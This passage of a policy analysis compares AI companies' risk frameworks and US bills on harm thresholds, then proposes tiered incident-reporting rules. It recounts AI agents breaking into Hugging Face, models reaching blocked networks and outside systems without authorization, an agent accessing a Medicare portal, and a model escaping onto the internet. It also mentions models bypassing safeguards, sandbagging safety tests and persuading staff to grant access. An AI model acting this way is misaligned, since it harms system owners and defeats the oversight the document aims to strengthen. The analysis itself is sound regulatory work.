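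If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the first definition requires about 40 times as many casualties as the second, or 200 times as much financial harm. It also equates one casualty with $100 million, five times the rate in SB 53. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the company uses both.

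OpenAI's lower figure also differs slightly from California's, because SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's wording mentions only fatalities. OpenAI's definition is open-ended enough to include an incident that injured many people and killed nobody, but an engineer who remembered only the number would miss it.

OpenAI sets a model's level by what the model can do, not by these figures. Severity helps select which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the 2025 framework covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The test for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity doesn't require an estimate of deaths or losses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company's Astra model met that level because, with the right tools and access,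 it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The governance framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Fixing the year is a good idea because a rival's careless release can't weaken the comparison, whereas it could under the FRONTIER Act's phrase "not publicly available". But search engines and ordinary software also improve, so by 2031 evaluators might blame a model for help that the novice would have found anyway.

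Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It explicitly does not adopt a statutory definition and leaves SB 53's thresholds to separate compliance documents. It does use numbers for capability, and its threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

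The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also describes that harm in words rather than numbers.

| Document | Term for the harm | Figures for the harm | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Severe harm" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries; hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability |
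| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Systemic risk" | More than 50 deaths; $1 billion | Capability |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "Catastrophic risk" | None | Capability or use |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe harm" | None | Capability |

A legislature shouldn't simply adopt these levels, because the companies bound by them can rewrite them. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February 24 and May 26, 2026, and the last changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

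Developers can change their harm figures too. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred to the death or severe harm of "many individuals", which became "thousands" in the 2025 version. The new word is more precise, but the company didn't need anyone's permission to choose it. It makes sense for developers to frequently revise their tests of what models can do, but a statute can still fix the number of deaths.

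### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration, not the text of any bill, and its figures are open to argument.

> 1. An incident reaches a tier if a model materially contributed to it and it meets any of that tier's figures in the table. It also reaches the tier if its deaths and economic loss, each as a percentage of the tier's figure, add up to at least 100%.
> 2. Ten people injured badly enough to need hospital admission count as one death.
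> 3. Economic loss includes the cost of restoring data and the loss of use of property. It excludes falls in share value and the developer's own spending on its response.
> 4. Lost service means person-hours without water, electricity, gas or telephone service in interruptions longer than two hours, or without emergency calls for any length of time.
> 5. Harms and listed events belong to one incident if they share an attacker, a plan or a fault in the model, until 30 days pass without a new one.
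> 6. Tier 2 also applies if the top of the estimated range for the chance of tier 3 harm within a year is above 1 in 1,000.
> 7. The Secretary may issue a stop order only if tier 3 harm is continuing, or if the best estimate of the chance of such harm within 90 days is at least 1 in 100.
> 8. A developer shall report these listed events within 72 hours, whatever harm they cause and even if they begin in a test:
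>    - someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights to a place the developer has not authorized
>    - the model gets past a password or other technical barrier into a computer system without its owner's permission
>    - the model reaches a network that the developer had blocked, unless the developer had told it to try
>    - the model keeps acting for more than a minute after an authorized person orders it to stop
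> 9. Two separate incidents with listed events within 12 months put the developer in tier 2. While a listed event continues, the Secretary may suspend the model for up to 72 hours.
> 10. The regulator shall adjust the dollar figures for consumer prices every January. Only Congress may change the other figures. The regulator may add listed events by rule, but an added event triggers only a report.

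| Tier | Deaths | Economic loss | Lost service | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | 1 | $15 million | 1 million person-hours | The developer reports within 72 hours |
| 2. Added safeguards | 10 | $150 million | 10 million person-hours | The developer proposes new safeguards within 14 days, and an outside assessor tests them before any wider release |
| 3. Stop order | 100 | $1.5 billion | 100 million person-hours | The Secretary may suspend the model, or some uses of it, for up to 45 days |

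### Why these figures?

Each tier treats a death as equivalent to $15 million, close to the $14.2 million the federal government uses as the value of a statistical life. Adding the percentages closes the gap in SB 53 for incidents that cause both deaths and economic loss but fall short of each threshold. The earlier example of 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage reaches 40% of tier 3's threshold for deaths and 60% of its threshold for economic loss, which is just enough to qualify. Lost service isn't included in the sum because businesses' losses in a blackout already count as economic loss.

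Ten injuries count as one death so that a mass poisoning can still reach a tier even if doctors save most of the victims. The nerve agent attack imagined earlier, with 12 deaths and 30 serious injuries, would score 15 and reach tier 2. The ratio is crude because it gives a broken leg and permanent blindness the same weight.

The figures rise tenfold from one tier to the next because reasonable estimates of harm often differ by about that much. An error of that size would usually move an incident by one tier, not from a report straight to a stop order. But a legislature might reasonably want finer steps, because incidents with 11 deaths and 99 deaths both fall in tier 2, which the families of the 99 would find hard to accept.

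The lost service figures are the least certain. Tier 2 starts at roughly the loss from the Carolina winter storm of January 2019, which is estimated at about 10 million person-hours. The hypothetical attack that cut power to 300,000 homes for two days caused 36 million person-hours of lost service and cost $200 million, so it would reach tier 2 on both measures. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring but proves little, because the clause's implied price of $15 per person-hour is a guess. Congress should check that price against utilities' outage records before using it.

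Tier 1 starts at one death, like the EU's definition of a serious incident. This low threshold will produce many reports that are hard to judge. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes give advice to someone who later dies, and the developer will have to decide whether the advice materially contributed. A higher threshold would spare the developer that decision, but patterns such as ten separate deaths after the same bad medical advice would go unreported.

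Tier 2 requires safeguards instead of a ban because the danger depends partly on how a developer manages the model. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but his argument is still a good reason to try fixing a model before withdrawing it.

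The probability for tier 2 comes from the British limit in the previous section, which allows 100 deaths once in 1,000 years if the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Tier 2 applies if any part of the estimated range reaches that probability, so uncertainty leads to more caution. OpenAI has similarly treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Under this rule, a pessimistic assessor could push a developer into tier 2, which is tolerable because the result is more testing. A stop order depends on the best estimate, so a single outlier can't trigger one.

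The casualty figure for a stop order is twice SB 53's, so the Secretary couldn't suspend a model solely because it was likely to help kill 60 people. The argument for the higher figure is that a suspension can also do harm, though some readers will find the result indefensible. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing shutdown rules. The text also lists milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. If emergency call centers relied on a model, and suspending it cut off calls for 2 million people for five hours, the order would cause 10 million person-hours of lost service, enough for tier 2.

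The 45-day limit copies the one on provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go to the D.C. Circuit. An expiry date requires the government to justify renewing an order, but officials might let one lapse while the danger continues.

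### Who may change a number?

Inflation lowers the real value of any fixed dollar threshold, so the clause requires the regulator to adjust the dollar figures for inflation every year, without a vote or a lobbying campaign. Federal agencies already make the same yearly adjustment to most civil penalties under a 2015 law.

Tying the figures to the official value of a statistical life would be riskier than tying them to a price index, because the Department of Transportation sets that value mainly to judge road and vehicle safety. If its economists changed their method and the value doubled, the monetary threshold for stopping an AI model would double to $3 billion without anyone having considered AI. A price index is harder to manipulate, and Congress can correct the ratio of dollars to deaths when it becomes outdated.

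The federal bills provide for updates mostly to the figures that decide who is covered. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds applies to compute, revenue and AI spending but not to the harm figures. Under the U.S. House text, officials would review the coverage thresholds at least every two years, consider inflation among other factors, and publish their conclusions. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

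Officials could only raise these thresholds. That makes sense for inflation, but the bill also lists advances in algorithmic efficiency as a factor, and those are a reason to lower the compute threshold. An official who found that dangerous models were being trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have to ask Congress to lower it.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year. That rulemaking power doesn't extend to the definition of a covered incident, which includes the thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million.

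Congress is right to keep control of the casualty figures, since they reflect how much harm the public will accept. An official who could lower the threshold from 100 deaths to 10 could turn a law about catastrophes into one about ordinary accidents. But Congress tends to leave numbers unchanged once it has enacted them, as the 1968 dollar amounts in the nuclear rule show. The clause should therefore require the regulator to publish every four years how many incidents reached each tier and recommend changes, and require Congress to vote on those recommendations.

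Measures of capability need much more upkeep. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI would base them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published. A threshold based on deaths avoids the comparison problem because a death counts the same whichever company's model contributed to it.

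### Four incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response in detail but doesn't estimate the damage to Hugging Face. If repairing and checking everything had taken 300 engineers four weeks, at $10,000 per engineer per week, it would have cost $12 million. That is below even the illustrative clause's reporting threshold and about 1% of SB 53's threshold.

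OpenAI's own costs may have been larger. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify whose "economic damages" count toward $100 million. If the costs of the developer's own precautions counted, a company that paused its training might cross the threshold while a careless company with an identical incident would not. The illustrative clause therefore excludes those costs.

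Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mentions three more incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. During evaluations, its Claude models reached the internet and accessed real companies' systems without authorization. Protos gives no figure for any damage.

An AI agent's reported access to a Medicare portal is harder to assess, because the loss depends on what the agent saw or copied. Opening a few pages might cause no measurable loss. If the agent copied a million patients' records, and notifying and protecting each patient cost $20, the loss would be $20 million. That would reach tier 1 but neither threshold in the existing texts, even though many patients would consider the exposure of their medical history worse than a $20 loss.

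OpenAI had another incident on September 20. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

| Event | SB 53's figures | AI Kill Switch Act's figures | AI Kill Switch Act's other triggers | Clause's figures | Clause's listed events |
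|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Apparently not met | Apparently not met, unless OpenAI's own costs count | Disputed | Probably not met | Yes, entry without permission |
| Anthropic breaches | Apparently not met | Apparently not met | Disputed | Probably not met | Yes, entry without permission |
| Medicare portal access | Apparently not met | Apparently not met | Depends on the agent's instructions | Depends on the records exposed | Yes, if the agent got past a barrier |
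| September network escape | Apparently not met | Apparently not met | Disputed | Probably not met | Yes, a blocked network |

So numerical triggers do miss low-damage warning events, and lowering the figures wouldn't solve the problem. A $100,000 threshold might catch the Hugging Face attack, but it would also catch many ordinary software failures and still miss a model that escaped for an hour and broke nothing. These events are alarming because of the ability they reveal, which may have little to do with the cost of the damage.

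SB 53's reporting duty would catch little more than its numerical harm thresholds, because it mostly leaves out a loss of control that hurts nobody. The FRONTIER Act comes closest among the American texts to catching real incidents, because it would require a report even when nobody is hurt. But it doesn't define "loss of control" or list breaking into an outside company's computers.

Under the illustrative clause, the September escape would have been OpenAI's second listed event within 12 months and would have put the company in tier 2. Anthropic's three breaches would have put it there too, unless they stemmed from a single fault. The consequences for OpenAI might have been modest, because it had already adopted many safeguards voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier models should now train without live internet access, and that each model needs a safety review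 before moving to the next stage. The main new requirement would have been an outside assessor.

A legal requirement would matter more for the next company that has to decide whether to pause. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI develops. Both companies benefit from rules that bind their rivals, but developers do have less incentive to pause when their rivals may continue.

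Counting repeated events gives companies a reason to monitor less, because a company with good monitoring will find more events than one that barely looks, and so will reach tier 2 sooner. The regulator would therefore need to set a minimum standard for monitoring and penalize hiding an event much more heavily than having one.

### Does an attack that begins in a test count?

The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing could apply to the Hugging Face attack, because CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the attack happened "during testing". The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's own systems weren't one.

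But the same definition also gives the developer an argument. Red-teaming must also simulate real conditions and use adversarial methods. "Other structured testing" must then lack at least one of these three features, which could be the controlled environment. A court would probably still favor the government when an outsider is harmed, since the exclusion makes most sense as a way to let developers provoke bad behavior safely. But the developer would have to decide within 15 days whether to report, long before any court ruled.

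The loss-of-control trigger may also miss systems that pursue an intended goal by unintended means, because it applies when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. CNA says the Hugging Face case shows that models can break rules or bypass safeguards "while pursuing assigned goals". If an agent is told to pass a test and breaks into a company to do so, the developer could say that it intended the goal and objected only to the method. The bill's examples, which include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, suggest that the trigger would still apply. Congress could remove the doubt by writing "a goal or method".

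The bill may not apply to the incident at all, because the attacking model was unreleased. The bill covers a company that operates a covered system, makes "such technology" available to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The government could argue that a company that qualifies through one model is covered for all its systems, which is probably what the drafters meant. The Secretary could confirm this reading in the yearly update to the definition of a covered company. Until then, coverage could be weakest for the most advanced models, which developers often test internally before selling.

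The illustrative clause avoids most of this because it depends on who owned the system that the model entered. A developer can have a model attack a copy of a bank's network every day without reporting anything, because the developer owns the copy, but it has to report the model getting into the bank's real network.

Blocked networks need a different rule, so the clause excludes attempts to reach them that the developer requested. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, to find weaknesses before another model does. If every success counted as a listed event, the company would have a reason to stop testing. The clause would still cover the September escape if nobody had told the model to try.

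### Do events of any size bring vagueness back?

A list of events that count at any size can bring back the vagueness that numbers were supposed to remove, as it does in the AI Kill Switch Act. For example, deciding whether a system has concealed an "intention" requires a theory of what AI systems intend. The bill excuses trivial violations that a company corrects within 30 days, but this only helps a company that reports late and doesn't clarify which events must be reported.

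The objection is weaker when the list describes facts that an engineer can check in a log, such as whether someone copied a file of weights, whether a model reached a blocked network, and how long it kept working after an order to stop. None of these checks requires estimating how many people might have died. The one-minute limit is realistic for research systems, since OpenAI can halt further output from its research work within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家. A system that serves millions of customers through other companies' software might need longer.

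Some judgment would remain, especially about whether access was permitted. American law has prohibited unauthorized access to computers since the 1980s, but the Supreme Court was still interpreting part of that prohibition in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). If an agent logged in with a password that a user had borrowed from a colleague, lawyers could disagree about whether the computer's owner had permitted it. The requirement of a technical barrier at least excludes an agent that reads a public web page against the site's terms of use.

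The remaining vagueness also does less harm than it would in the main tiers, because a single listed event leads only to a report, or to a 72-hour suspension while the event continues. A developer that misreads "permission" may have to write an unnecessary report, whereas one that misreads "major security risk" in the Center for AI Policy's model bill could face a criminal charge.

A regulator could still receive too many reports. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every incident report from a developer, which is manageable with 50 reports a year but not with 50,000. A regulator could accept a monthly summary of common events that caused no loss, such as agents using borrowed passwords, and keep the 72-hour deadline for everything else.

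A factual list will also miss some dangers. A model might deliberately do badly on safety tests, or gradually persuade employees to give it more access, without crossing any technical barrier. Adding "or any similar event" would cover such cases but would also bring back the vagueness.

The developer's own alarms would make a better catch-all. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A statute could require a report whenever a developer, following its own procedures, pauses a frontier model for safety reasons. This would record the event even if nobody had foreseen its cause. A developer might respond by making its alarms less sensitive, so the regulator would have to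 approve the procedures and test them without warning.
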